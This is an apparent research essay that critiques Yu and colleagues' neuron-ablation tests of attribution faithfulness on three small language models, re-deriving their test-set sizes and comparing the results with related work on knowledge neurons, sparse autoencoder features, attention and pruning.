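Yu and colleagues very probably tested on AVeriTeC's development set, which has 500 claims, rather than its test set, which has 1,000. All their AVeriTeC sufficiency rates are multiples of 0.2%, or one claim in 500. They also seem to have tested on CommonsenseQA's validation set, which has 1,221 questions according to Hugging Face, rather than its test set, which has 1,140. A rate of 65.27% is 797 questions out of 1,221, while no average over three runs on 1,140 questions rounds to that number. They also used only 8,767 of the 9,741 training questions, or 90%. They presumably held out the rest to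 choose the best version of each model, which left the validation set free for testing.

We can't tell from the rates which MNLI validation set they come from, but it hardly matters because the two sets listed on Hugging Face are nearly the same size, with 9,815 and 9,832 pairs.

One percentage point is therefore about 5 claims on AVeriTeC, 98 pairs on MNLI and 12 questions on CommonsenseQA. The next table gives the gaps between the top neuron and the random neuron in numbers of instances, which are positive where the top neuron preserved more predictions.

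| Model | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | +5 | +3 | −⅓ |
| Pythia-410m | −1 | −2 | −⅓ |
| BLOOM-560m | +4 | +11 | +1 |

A third of a question means one question in total over the three runs.

Five claims are too few to establish a difference. Even if the top neuron and the random neuron differed on only five claims, and the top neuron passed the test on all five, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. The 11 pairs for BLOOM-560m might be more than chance, but they are about 0.1% of the test set.

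### What a pass says about the ranking

Almost any neuron passes the sufficiency test about as often as the top-ranked one, so a pass is not evidence for the ranking. The top neuron may still be important in the intact model, but showing that requires a test on which unimportant neurons do worse.

The CommonsenseQA results suggest that the remaining neuron makes almost no difference. OPT-125m kept 1,000 of its 1,221 answers whether the neuron left on was the top neuron, the IF-Neuron or the GD-Neuron. The last two come from influential training examples instead of the test question. Pythia-410m kept 797 answers with each of the three methods. The simplest explanation is that each model keeps the same answers whichever neuron is left on, and would keep them with none left on.

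MNLI is a partial exception. Pythia-410m kept about 87.7% of its predictions with IF-Neurons or GD-Neurons, 1.5 points (nearly 150 pairs) more than with a random neuron. BLOOM-560m kept 81.0%, 1.3 points fewer than with a random neuron. Yu and colleagues describe the differences between these methods and the random baseline as less than one point, which doesn't match their table. The choice of neuron can therefore matter slightly, but these methods are a weak guide to which neurons are important, because they did better than a random choice in one model and worse in the other.

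These larger gaps may come from keeping the same neuron repeatedly, because both methods draw on very few training examples for MNLI (102 for Pythia-410m). If that neuron pushes close decisions towards one label, it will raise or lower the rate for the whole test set, whether or not it contributed to the original predictions.

The study did not include a run with all MLP neurons turned off. If OPT-125m still kept 87% of its verdicts in such a run, the top neuron would account for at most one more percentage point. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) include a similar comparison in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together on many prompts, and test each group within the layers it occupies. They compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, rather than labels, using the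 KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

For a group to count as sufficient on a prompt, the divergence must be at most 0.2 when the other MLP neurons in those layers are zeroed, and at least 0.7 when the group is zeroed too. Both runs leave on a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts. If the prediction survives the second run, the group can't pass, because it isn't needed to preserve the prediction.

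One of Shilov and colleagues' groups has six neurons in six layers, which make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts that end in "an", the median divergence was 3.15 when they set every neuron in those layers to zero, and 0.053 when they zeroed all but these six. The 0.053 is evidence for the group only in comparison with the 3.15.

Yu and colleagues' test might also separate good rankings from bad ones at larger values of r. With one neuron left, Pythia-410m changes its answer to 424 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, so keeping more neurons could restore many answers. If the top 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons restored more of them than random sets of the same size, that would be some evidence for the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues did something similar for words by averaging over five rationale sizes, but Yu and colleagues report sufficiency only for r = 1.

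## Comprehensiveness: switching the top neurons off

The sufficiency test gave almost the same result whichever neuron stayed on, so it couldn't separate good rankings from bad ones. The comprehensiveness test does the reverse, turning off only the top-ranked neurons and leaving the rest of the model running. If the ranking is good, this should change more predictions than turning off the same number of random neurons. When Yu and colleagues ran the test, turning off the top neurons changed far more predictions than turning off random ones in some cases, and no more in others.

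### How to read the scores

To test comprehensiveness, Yu and colleagues follow the same procedure as for sufficiency, except that they set the top r neurons to zero instead of all the others. If the label changes, they call those r neurons comprehensive. They use r = 100, compared with r = 1 for sufficiency, and again include a baseline with randomly chosen neurons.

The published scores are easy to misread because the paper describes them inconsistently. It defines the score as the number of instances whose label changes, so higher would be better. But the caption above the results calls the scores percentages of preserved predictions, with an arrow showing that lower is better. The discussion of the results then refers to changed predictions again.

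The caption is almost certainly right. If the numbers were changed predictions, turning off 100 random neurons in OPT-125m would change 99.93% of its verdicts on AVeriTeC, while turning off all but one random neuron would change only 87%. It is hard to see how turning off 100 neurons could change more verdicts than turning off 36,863. If the numbers are preserved predictions, the model keeps 99.93% of its verdicts in the first case and 87% in the second, which is plausible. The scores below are therefore preservation rates, and a good ranking should have a low score.

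### A hundred neurons off

A hundred neurons are 0.27% of the MLP neurons in OPT-125m and 0.10% of those in each of the other two models. With these neurons switched off, the models kept the following percentages of their predictions.

| Model | Neurons turned off | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Integrated gradients | 67.80 | 94.99 | 100.0 |
| OPT-125m | IF-Neurons | 98.60 | 99.76 | 100.0 |
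| OPT-125m | GD-Neurons | 96.20 | 99.67 | 100.0 |
| OPT-125m | Random | 99.93 | 99.77 | 99.34 |
| Pythia-410m | Integrated gradients | 99.84 | 99.82 | 99.84 |
| Pythia-410m | IF-Neurons | 100.0 | 99.91 | 99.75 |
| Pythia-410m | GD-Neurons | 100.0 | 99.95 | 99.75 |
| Pythia-410m | Random | 99.93 | 99.90 | 99.65 |
| BLOOM-560m | Integrated gradients | 68.80 | 94.69 | 99.67 |
| BLOOM-560m | IF-Neurons | 95.20 | 99.95 | 99.75 |
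| BLOOM-560m | GD-Neurons | 88.80 | 98.85 | 99.92 |
| BLOOM-560m | Random | 99.80 | 99.89 | 99.48 |

Switching off the neurons that integrated gradients ranks highest changes 161 of OPT-125m's verdicts on AVeriTeC, very probably out of 500. Switching off random neurons changes one verdict in total over three runs. For BLOOM-560m, switching off the top neurons changes 156 verdicts, compared with one per run for random neurons. The effect on MNLI is smaller but still clear. Of roughly 9,800 predictions, about 490 change for OPT-125m and 520 for BLOOM-560m, compared with about 23 and 11 for random neurons. Yu and colleagues write that integrated gradients does "slightly better" than the other methods on these two datasets, but this understates its lead on AVeriTeC, which is about 30 points in one model and 20 in another.

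These results are evidence for the ranking that the sufficiency test did not reveal. One likely reason is that the comprehensiveness test is much closer to what the scores measure, since it turns neurons off in an otherwise intact model.

In Pythia-410m, however, the top-ranked neurons hardly matter on any dataset. The size of the set can't explain this, since BLOOM-560m has the same number of MLP neurons and loses almost a third of its verdicts on AVeriTeC. Pythia may spread its computation over more neurons, or the scores may be less accurate for it. Repeating the test with 1,000 or 10,000 neurons could help distinguish these explanations, but Yu and colleagues report only r = 100. One of the Pythia numbers may be an error. No average over three runs on 500 claims comes to 99.84%, and the same number appears in the CommonsenseQA column. The nearest possible values are 99.80% and 99.87%,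 so the conclusion would be the same.

The CommonsenseQA results are stranger still, because in all three models turning off the top-ranked neurons changes fewer answers than turning off random ones: none against eight in OPT-125m, two against about four in Pythia-410m, and four against about six in BLOOM-560m. Part of the reason may be that the models score each of the five candidate answers separately and choose the one with the highest score. If the top-ranked neurons raise the score of any candidate, good or bad, turning them off would lower all five scores by similar amounts and leave their order unchanged. Yu and colleagues don't report the scores, so this is only a guess.

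### Neurons from training examples

Yu and colleagues also conclude that IF-Neurons and GD-Neurons, the two rankings that start from influential training examples, differ from random neurons by less than 1.0 on both tests. However, five of the 18 comprehensiveness comparisons show a larger difference. The largest is 11 points, or 55 claims, for GD-Neurons in BLOOM-560m on AVeriTeC. The model keeps 88.80% of its verdicts with those neurons off and 99.80% with random neurons off. IF-Neurons in the same model differ from random neurons by 4.6 points.

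These numbers may understate how well the two methods do. If several of the 100 training examples used to build a list have the same top neuron, the list contains repeats and the test turns off fewer than 100 different neurons. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the repeats. If they didn't, the comparison with 100 random neurons puts these methods at a disadvantage.

Still, both methods do far worse than integrated gradients applied to the test instance itself. Their neurons largely overlap with the ones integrated gradients finds directly, and this overlap is the simplest explanation for their success on AVeriTeC.

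### What the changed verdicts show

A preservation rate of 68% means that 32% of the verdicts changed, but we can't tell from the rate what they changed to. As in the sufficiency test, the ablated model might answer "refuted" to every claim. In that case, the top neurons would be necessary for the other three verdicts but not for "refuted".

The published numbers don't rule this out. The limit on the intact model's accuracy, calculated the same way as for sufficiency, is 0.93 for OPT-125m and 0.92 for BLOOM-560m, and both models scored 0.72. Counting the changes by verdict would settle this. If the ablation turned "refuted" into other verdicts as often as it turned other verdicts into "refuted", the neurons would be doing more than moving the model off its default.

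The two tests also use sets of different sizes. Yu and colleagues keep only the top neuron in the sufficiency test and remove the top 100 in the comprehensiveness test, so the results don't show whether any single set is both sufficient and comprehensive. Turning off only the neuron that seemed sufficient might change nothing, and keeping only the 100 neurons whose removal changes a third of the verdicts might not preserve the predictions.

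Counting labels hides changes in the model's confidence here too. Confidence may rise when the neurons are off, which would mean that they had been lowering the prediction's probability. The 100% for OPT-125m on CommonsenseQA could accompany a rise or a fall, and measuring the change in probability would show which.

### Changes in probability

Most other experiments that ablate highly ranked neurons measure probability. Dai and colleagues found that zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons in BERT lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by their raw activation.

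Doubling the activations of the knowledge neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 31%, while doubling those of the most active neurons lowered it by 1.27%. This helps with a common worry about ablation, that zero may be an unusual value for a neuron and the model may simply malfunction. Doubled activations are unusual too, but general damage to the model would not explain why they made the correct answer more likely.

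A comprehensiveness test should ideally show that the neurons matter for this prediction in particular, not for everything the model does. Dai and colleagues checked something similar for four relations, such as a person's place of birth. For each relation, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among its facts, which has the same effect as setting those neurons' activations to zero on every input. They then measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct words.

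| Relation | Perplexity on this relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450.0 → 2996.0 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2279.0 → 5202.0 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

Switching off a relation's top neurons mostly damages that relation. The experiment has no random baseline, but if switching off these 20 neurons had damaged the model in general, it would have raised the second column as much as the first.

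Dai and colleagues come closest to counting changed answers in an experiment on editing facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of a fact's neurons and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The model dropped its old answer in 48.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% when they edited random neurons. This confirms that the choice of neurons matters, but it doesn't show what turning them off would do, because the edit also pushes the model strongly towards another answer.

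### Ten neurons and a thousand

Yu and Ananiadou ran a similar test on larger models. They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept those where the correct word was among the model's top ten predictions. That left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they zeroed the parameters of the ten MLP neurons with the highest log-probability scores.

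Switching off the top ten neurons lowered the average probability of the correct word from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Both drops are more than half, although ten neurons are only about 0.005% of the MLP neurons in GPT2-large and 0.003% in Llama-7B.

They also measured the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 point for coming first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. This measure is more detailed than labels but less detailed than probabilities, and it falls when the answer slips down the ranking, even if the answer was never first. Switching off the top neurons lowered it from 0.361 to 0.201 in GPT2-large and from 0.551 to 0.312 in Llama-7B.

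In a larger ablation, Yu and Ananiadou turned off 1,000 MLP neurons in the earlier layers that help to activate important attention neurons in later layers. This lowered the probability of the correct word by 95% in both GPT2-large and Llama-7B, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. The 1,000 neurons are about 0.5% of the total in GPT2-large and about 0.3% in Llama-7B. Turning off 100 neurons in OPT-125m, a share close to that in Llama-7B, left two thirds of its verdicts on AVeriTeC unchanged.

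The tasks differ too much for this to show that the larger models depend more on a few neurons. A predicted word competes with thousands of others, so any damage that makes the model less certain will lower the word's probability. A verdict has only three competitors, so a classifier may still give the same verdict after losing most of its information.

### Neurons and features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it may be the wrong unit to remove. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, which researchers hope will correspond to one recognisable thing more often than a neuron does.

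Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma-2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on facts from the same collection that Dai and colleagues used. They found the neurons with a variant of integrated gradients and chose the most active features of the residual stream after the MLP layer. Turning off the selected neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by about 45% in relative terms, while turning off the selected features lowered it by about 85%. With only one unit off, the drop was about 20% for a neuron and 60% for a feature.

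The comparison favours residual stream features. The stream carries the output of all earlier layers, so a feature there can include information from attention and from many MLP layers, while a neuron adds only one vector in one layer. Features of the MLP activations are a closer match for neurons. They also had a much larger effect than neurons, though a slightly smaller one than residual stream features.

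The other advantage of neurons is that setting one to zero doesn't require converting the activations into another form, so its score contains no conversion error. To turn off a feature, Chen and colleagues convert the activations into features, set the chosen feature to zero, convert the result back and put it in place of the original activations. The conversion isn't perfect, so it can lower the answer's probability even when no feature is off. Suppose that probability is 0.60 in the intact model, 0.40 after the conversion alone, and 0.30 after the conversion with one feature off. Chen and colleagues compare 0.60 with 0.30 and get a drop of 50%, but the feature itself accounts only for the drop from 0.40 to 0.30, which is 25%.

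A control run with the conversion applied and every feature left on would separate the effect of the conversion from the effect of switching features off. Without that control, the experiment shows that neurons found by integrated gradients considerably affect factual answers in larger models, but how much larger the features' effect is remains uncertain.

### Highly ranked neurons that work against the answer

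So far, turning off highly ranked neurons has either lowered the answer's probability or made little difference, but it can also raise the probability. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top ten neurons in each of several rankings and measured these average probabilities for the correct word.

| Neurons set to zero | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Top 10 by log-probability score | 3.4% | 9.2% |
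| Top 10 by length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Top 10 by size of the activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Top 10 by activation × length | 8.1% | 22.6% |

Removing the most active neurons makes the correct word slightly more likely in both models. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons support competing words. For example, a neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and 3 to the logit of "the" makes "Paris" less likely if "the" is already fairly likely.

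The size of an activation doesn't depend on the answer, so it is not surprising that this ranking includes such neurons. It is more surprising that integrated gradients also picks them, because it scores neurons by their effect on a particular answer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients method to 20 factual prompts in GPT-2 Small, scoring only the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer, and then set the 20 top-ranked neurons to zero. The probability of the target word rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, hardly changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

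According to Balogh, these neurons mostly raise the probability of common function words such as "the", "in" and "and". The fact reaches the last layer through the residual stream, and removing the neurons leaves the answer with less competition from those words. The rankings fit this account, since eight of the neurons appear in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers are as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". By contrast, Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap in BERT between the neurons for facts with different relations.

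The neurons in this layer can also help the model. Balogh turned off 20 neurons he had identified as part of a general mechanism for adjusting predictions, and this raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 31.79 to 32.44. Some of these neurons also appear in the factual rankings. Favouring function words presumably helps with ordinary text, where such words are common, but hurts when the next word is a rare name.

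The experiment covers one small model, one layer and 20 prompts. It doesn't overturn Dai and colleagues' results in BERT, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons they identified behave the same way. But it shows that a group of neurons can rank high under integrated gradients without supporting the answer.

### How the ranking can get the direction wrong

This can happen in at least three ways, although it seems impossible at first. If a neuron's exact score is the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero, then zeroing a neuron with a positive score must lower the probability.

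Neurons can be ranked by the absolute value of their scores. A neuron with a score of −0.30 then ranks above one with a score of 0.05, even though turning off the first neuron raises the answer's probability by 0.30. Balogh doesn't say whether his ranking used the sign, but he describes the neurons as control points with a large influence on the output, which would fit a ranking by absolute value.

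Interactions between neurons can also reverse the direction, even if every score is exact and positive. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" and can choose among four words. One neuron adds 1 to the logit of "the", adds 3 to "London" and subtracts 3 from "Berlin". Another adds 1 to "the", subtracts 3 from "London" and adds 3 to "Berlin". Neither affects "Paris". The logits and the resulting probability of "Paris" are:

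| | Paris | the | London | Berlin | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| First neuron off | 2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Second neuron off | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.24 |
| Both neurons off | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Each neuron scores about 0.20, because turning off either one lets a wrong city take over. Turning both off removes their effects on the cities together, so the only net change is the loss of the push towards "the", and "Paris" becomes more likely than it was at the start. A ranking of single neurons would put both at the top as support for "Paris", but zeroing them together would show that the pair makes "Paris" less likely.

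The score may also be for a different answer from the one the experimenter measures. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025) scored neurons for whichever token the model gave the highest logit, whether or not it was correct. It averaged the scores over about ten examples and removed the top-scoring neurons in a single layer. In Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy rose from 44.90% to 49.68% on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice test, and by 7.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing random neurons generally didn't help.

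When a model is wrong, the neurons that support its prediction lower the probability of the correct answer. Turning them off can therefore change the prediction, as the comprehensiveness test requires, and also improve accuracy. So a test of faithfulness has to measure the probability of the model's own prediction, whereas a study of stored facts measures the probability of the correct answer.

Ali and colleagues searched for the layer and the share of neurons whose removal gave the best accuracy. In some layers, removing the top-scoring neurons made the model worse. Their gains therefore show that some layers contain groups of highly ranked neurons that push the model away from the correct answer, but not that highly ranked neurons usually do so.

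## Why one remaining neuron can be enough

The models kept most of their predictions whichever single MLP neuron stayed on, so the choice of neuron probably doesn't explain the result. Attention may carry the answer without the neurons. The ablation may have covered only a small part of the model. Choosing among a few labels may take very little information, or the ablated model may give nearly every input the same label. These explanations can all be partly true, but experiments that Yu and colleagues didn't run could distinguish them.

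### Attention and the residual stream

Yu and colleagues attribute the surviving predictions to the attention layers and infer that much of the model's knowledge lies outside the MLP neurons. They cite a 2019 argument by Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention weights affect predictions, but that argument is about whether attention weights can explain a prediction, so it doesn't show what a transformer can do without its MLP neurons. In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues call the attention explanation a hypothesis and leave it for future work.

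One remaining neuron can be enough to preserve a model's answer because a logit is a sum. Suppose a classifier chooses between "refuted" and "supported", and call the logit of "refuted" minus the logit of "supported" the margin. For one claim, attention contributes 2.0 to the margin, and three MLP neurons contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, or 0.6 together. The intact model has a margin of 2.6 and predicts "refuted". The margin is 2.5 with only the first neuron on, 1.8 with only the third, and 2.0 with none. The model predicts "refuted" for all eight choices of which neurons stay on. Every set of neurons, including the empty one, therefore passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test.

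Yu and colleagues found that a random neuron does as well as the top-ranked one, as we would expect if all predictions worked like this. But not all of them can, because turning off the top 100 neurons in OPT-125m changed 161 of the 500 verdicts on AVeriTeC. Turning off all the neurons but one changed only 60. So for at least 101 claims, the verdict changed when the top 0.3% of neurons were off, even though it stayed the same when nearly all of them were.

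This can happen if large contributions from the neurons cancel. Suppose the top neurons contribute 3.0 and the others −2.4. The total is still 0.6, so the margin is still 2.6 with all the neurons on and 2.0 with all of them off. But with only the top neurons off, the margin is 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the verdict changes. Neurons can have a large effect on a verdict even if the model would give the same verdict with all of them off, so a high sufficiency rate is only weak evidence that they contribute little.

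Both versions of the example keep attention's contribution fixed at 2.0. In a real model it would change, because every attention layer after the first block reads a residual stream that includes the output of earlier neurons. Experiments are needed to determine whether attention still works without that output.

### How attention and neurons depend on each other

In *Knowledge Localization*, which preceded their comparison of neurons with sparse autoencoder features, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how attention affects knowledge neurons. They gave factual prompts to GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b and suppressed the attention scores at the token positions that received the most attention in each head. The activations of the prompt's knowledge neurons fell considerably, while those of other neurons changed little. The probability of the answer also fell. They conclude that attention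 selects the neurons that express a fact.

The neurons that attribution selects for a fact depend on how the query is worded. For each fact, Chen and colleagues found the knowledge neurons for several paraphrases and calculated what share of them recurred in at least two paraphrases. If five paraphrases lead to 20 neurons and only one recurs, the share is 0.05. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of the facts fell below their consistency threshold under all three attribution methods they tried. For these facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording had a success score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. They call this query localization, because the neurons depend more on the query than on the fact.

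If this is right, attention and MLP neurons are successive steps in answering a factual question. Suppressing attention also deactivates the neurons it would have selected, so not all of the resulting damage can be attributed to attention itself. Attention also should not produce the answer by itself when nearly all the neurons are off. The evidence would be stronger with a run that suppressed attention at random positions, since disturbing the most attended positions may harm the model in many ways.

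Attention also depends on the neurons. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed either attention heads or MLP neurons from GPT-2 small, which has the same number of MLP neurons as OPT-125m. They tested the model on two tasks. In one, it reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". In the other, it reads that something lasted from, say, 1732 to 17__ and should fill the blank with a number above 32. They also measured perplexity on short stories. The results for heads and neurons removed at random are below.

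| Removed at random | Perplexity | Correct name | Correct year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| 30% of neurons | 102.1 | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| 30% of heads | 140.1 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 50% of neurons | 300.5 | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| 50% of heads | 140.7 | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| 70% of neurons | 1,126 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 70% of heads | 538.4 | 41.6% | 8.2% |

A coin toss would pick the correct name half the time. With 30% of its neurons gone, GPT-2 small did worse than that, although every attention head was still in place. In another run, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the neurons according to the size of their incoming weights, and accuracy on the names fell to 17.7%. One of the heads that normally copies the correct name now gave it 5% of its attention and gave the wrong name 65%. The head still worked, but it had relied on neurons to know where to attend. (The paper describes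 the removed neurons as those with the smallest weights in one place and the largest in another, so it is unclear which neurons the head relied on.)

Accuracy on the names rises again, from 35.6% to 47.9%, as more neurons are turned off. Turning off some neurons makes the model choose the wrong name more often than the right one, but with most of them off its choices are close to chance. Something similar may have happened to OPT-125m on AVeriTeC, where turning off 100 neurons changed more verdicts than turning off nearly all of them.

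The table doesn't show whether heads or neurons matter more. Removing neurons raises perplexity more than removing heads at 50% and 70%, but less at 30%. Removing a given percentage of neurons also removes about twice as many weights as removing the same percentage of heads, because GPT-2 small has about 57 million weights in its neurons and about 28 million in its heads. Each row also seems to come from a single random draw.

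In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) masked the highest-ranked heads and neurons in OLMo-7B, a larger model. They used 906 subject-object pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and counted how often the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Masking the top 1% of MLP neurons lowered this rate by 96%, averaged over training checkpoints. Masking the top ten heads, also about 1% of the total, lowered it by 50%. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only 8 of 64 separate MLPs per layer, the drops were 35% for neurons and 9% for heads.

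Here too, the groups contain different numbers of weights, and without a random baseline we can't tell how much of the 96% is general damage. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most factual knowledge lies outside the MLP neurons. Yu and Ananiadou also found important neurons in both attention and MLP layers for all six types of knowledge they studied.

Results from GPT-2 small suggest that OPT-125m should not be able to keep 88% of its classifications after losing nearly all its neurons at every layer and position. Either its classification tasks depend far less on the neurons than predicting names and years does, or the ablation left many of the neurons working.

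### Which layers and positions

An MLP neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so a description of an ablation has to specify both the layers and the positions it covers. Yu and colleagues specify neither. Their formula sets all neurons outside the selected set to zero but doesn't define the full set of neurons. Their phrase "the MLP layer" could mean one particular layer or MLP layers in general.

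The code doesn't settle the question either. NLPExplorer, an index of language-processing papers, lists one link for Yu and colleagues' paper, to the toolkit *knowledge-neurons*. This suggests that they used or adapted the toolkit, but its documentation lists only versions of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo as supported models. They would have had to extend it to OPT, Pythia and BLOOM, and they could have changed the scope of the ablation too. If they kept the toolkit's default, the ablation covered only the last position.

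The possible scopes differ greatly in size. A random sample of AVeriTeC training examples averaged 163 tokens per input. For an input of that length, OPT-125m computes about 6 million neuron activations, and the sufficiency test would set the following numbers of them to zero, depending on the scope.

| Scope of the ablation | Activations set to zero | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, last position | 3,071 | 0.05% |
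| All layers, last position | 36,863 | 0.6% |
| One layer, all positions | 500,573 | 8.3% |
| All layers, all positions | 6,008,669 | almost 100% |

If the ablation covered all layers but only the last position, the MLP layers would process the first 162 tokens exactly as in the intact model, because each position in an autoregressive model receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Most of the MLP layers' output could still reach the verdict through attention.

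Some of the most important MLP computation happens before the last position. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought back the answer, "Seattle". The MLP layers in the middle of the model were decisive at the last token of the subject's name. Here that token is part of "Needle", three words before the end of the prompt. Turning off neurons only at "downtown" would leave those MLP layers running at "Needle".

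If the ablation covered all layers at all positions, only one neuron, the embeddings, the attention layers and fixed parameters such as biases would remain. Keeping 88% of the verdicts would then be remarkable and would support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the predictions depend little on MLP neurons. With the narrower scope, the same 88% would show only that the predictions depend little on MLP neurons at the last position.

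The ablation may also have covered only one layer. If that was the layer containing the selected neuron, the results should have varied with the choice of neuron, since turning off the first layer is unlikely to have the same effect as turning off the last. But on CommonsenseQA, OPT-125m kept almost exactly the same number of answers whichever neuron stayed on. The ablated layer therefore probably didn't change with the neuron, though the ablation could have covered the same single layer every time.

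The differences between tasks slightly favour the last position. In CommonsenseQA, if the candidate answer comes after the question, the last token is part of the candidate, so the ablation would disrupt the processing of an important word. In MNLI, the last token is often only a full stop. As this would predict, all three models kept fewer predictions on CommonsenseQA than on MNLI, but the comparison is inconclusive because CommonsenseQA is also the harder task.

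### A choice among few labels

Choosing between three or four labels may take much less information than predicting a word. The vector at the last position of OPT-125m has 768 numbers. If the classification layer is a single matrix, it scores each label by multiplying this vector by that label's weights. Only the differences between scores matter, so with four labels the predicted label depends on just three directions in the 768-dimensional space. An ablation can change the vector a lot in all the other directions without changing the predicted label.

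Removing neurons can disrupt a model's choice even when it has few options, as it did when GPT-2 small chose between two names. But GPT-2 small had learned only to predict the next word, whereas Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the labels that the test compares. Fine-tuning may have made the few directions for those labels unusually robust.

The tasks may also allow shortcuts. Yu and colleagues tested their models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither sentence follows from the other. The three models scored between 50% and 51%, about as well as guessing between the two possible answers. This suggests that on MNLI they rely partly on cues such as how many words the two sentences share. Attention can match words at different positions, so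 it may be able to detect such a cue with little contribution from the neurons.

Having few labels also makes it more likely that the ablated model picks the original label by luck. Suppose the model keeps its original label for a share s of the instances and chooses at random among k labels for the rest. Then

preservation rate = s + (1 − s)/k

For OPT-125m on MNLI, the rate is 0.888 and k is 3, so s is 0.83. Lucky guesses account for about 6 of the 88.8 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, they account for about 5 points in OPT-125m and 9 in Pythia-410m. Most of the preserved answers therefore need another explanation.

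The number of labels doesn't predict the results well either. MNLI has the fewest labels and, as expected, the highest preservation rate in every model. But BLOOM-560m kept only 70.6% of its predictions on AVeriTeC, which has four labels, compared with 76.0% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. AVeriTeC should be easier still because "refuted" is so common. The size of the original margins probably matters too, but Yu and colleagues don't report it.

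### One label for everything

The ablated model might give every instance the same label. Removing the neurons makes this more likely, because an MLP layer usually also adds a bias, a vector that is the same for every input. Turning off the neurons leaves the bias in place, and it may favour one label.

The earlier comparison with accuracy did not quite rule this out for OPT-125m on AVeriTeC. But it is very unlikely, because the intact model would have had to label nearly every refuted claim correctly and also be right nearly every time it gave another verdict.

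A model that always answers "refuted" would keep the same number of verdicts whichever neuron stays on. BLOOM-560m kept 353 verdicts with the top-ranked neuron, 350 with the IF-Neuron or the GD-Neuron, and an average of 349 with a random neuron. These counts differ, so it can't have given the same label to every claim in all of these runs, but they are close enough that it may have answered "refuted" to nearly every claim. The same is true of Pythia-410m, which kept 388 or 389 verdicts in each case.

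If BLOOM-560m tends towards "refuted" when it loses neurons, this would also explain why its two results on AVeriTeC are so similar. It kept 353 verdicts with only the top neuron on and 344 with the top 100 neurons off. The first ablation turns off nearly a thousand times as many neurons as the second, but if both produce "refuted" almost everywhere, they would preserve almost the same number of verdicts. OPT-125m kept 440 and 339 verdicts in the same tests, so at most one of the two ablations can have had this effect on it.

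MNLI is balanced, and the earlier comparison with the models' accuracy rules out that the ablated models give every pair the same label. A strong preference for one label is also unlikely. Suppose the intact OPT-125m gave each of the three labels to a third of the pairs. The ablation changed 11% of its answers, so the ablated model gave any one label to at most 33% + 11% = 44% of the pairs. The limits for Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m are 47% and 51%. These limits depend on how evenly the intact models spread their answers, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

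Attention must have played some part on MNLI, because the last token contains almost no information about whether one sentence follows from the other, and only attention can bring information from other positions. Yu and colleagues are therefore right that attention helps to preserve the predictions. But attention may have moved the output of MLP neurons still running at earlier positions, in which case it was not a substitute for them.

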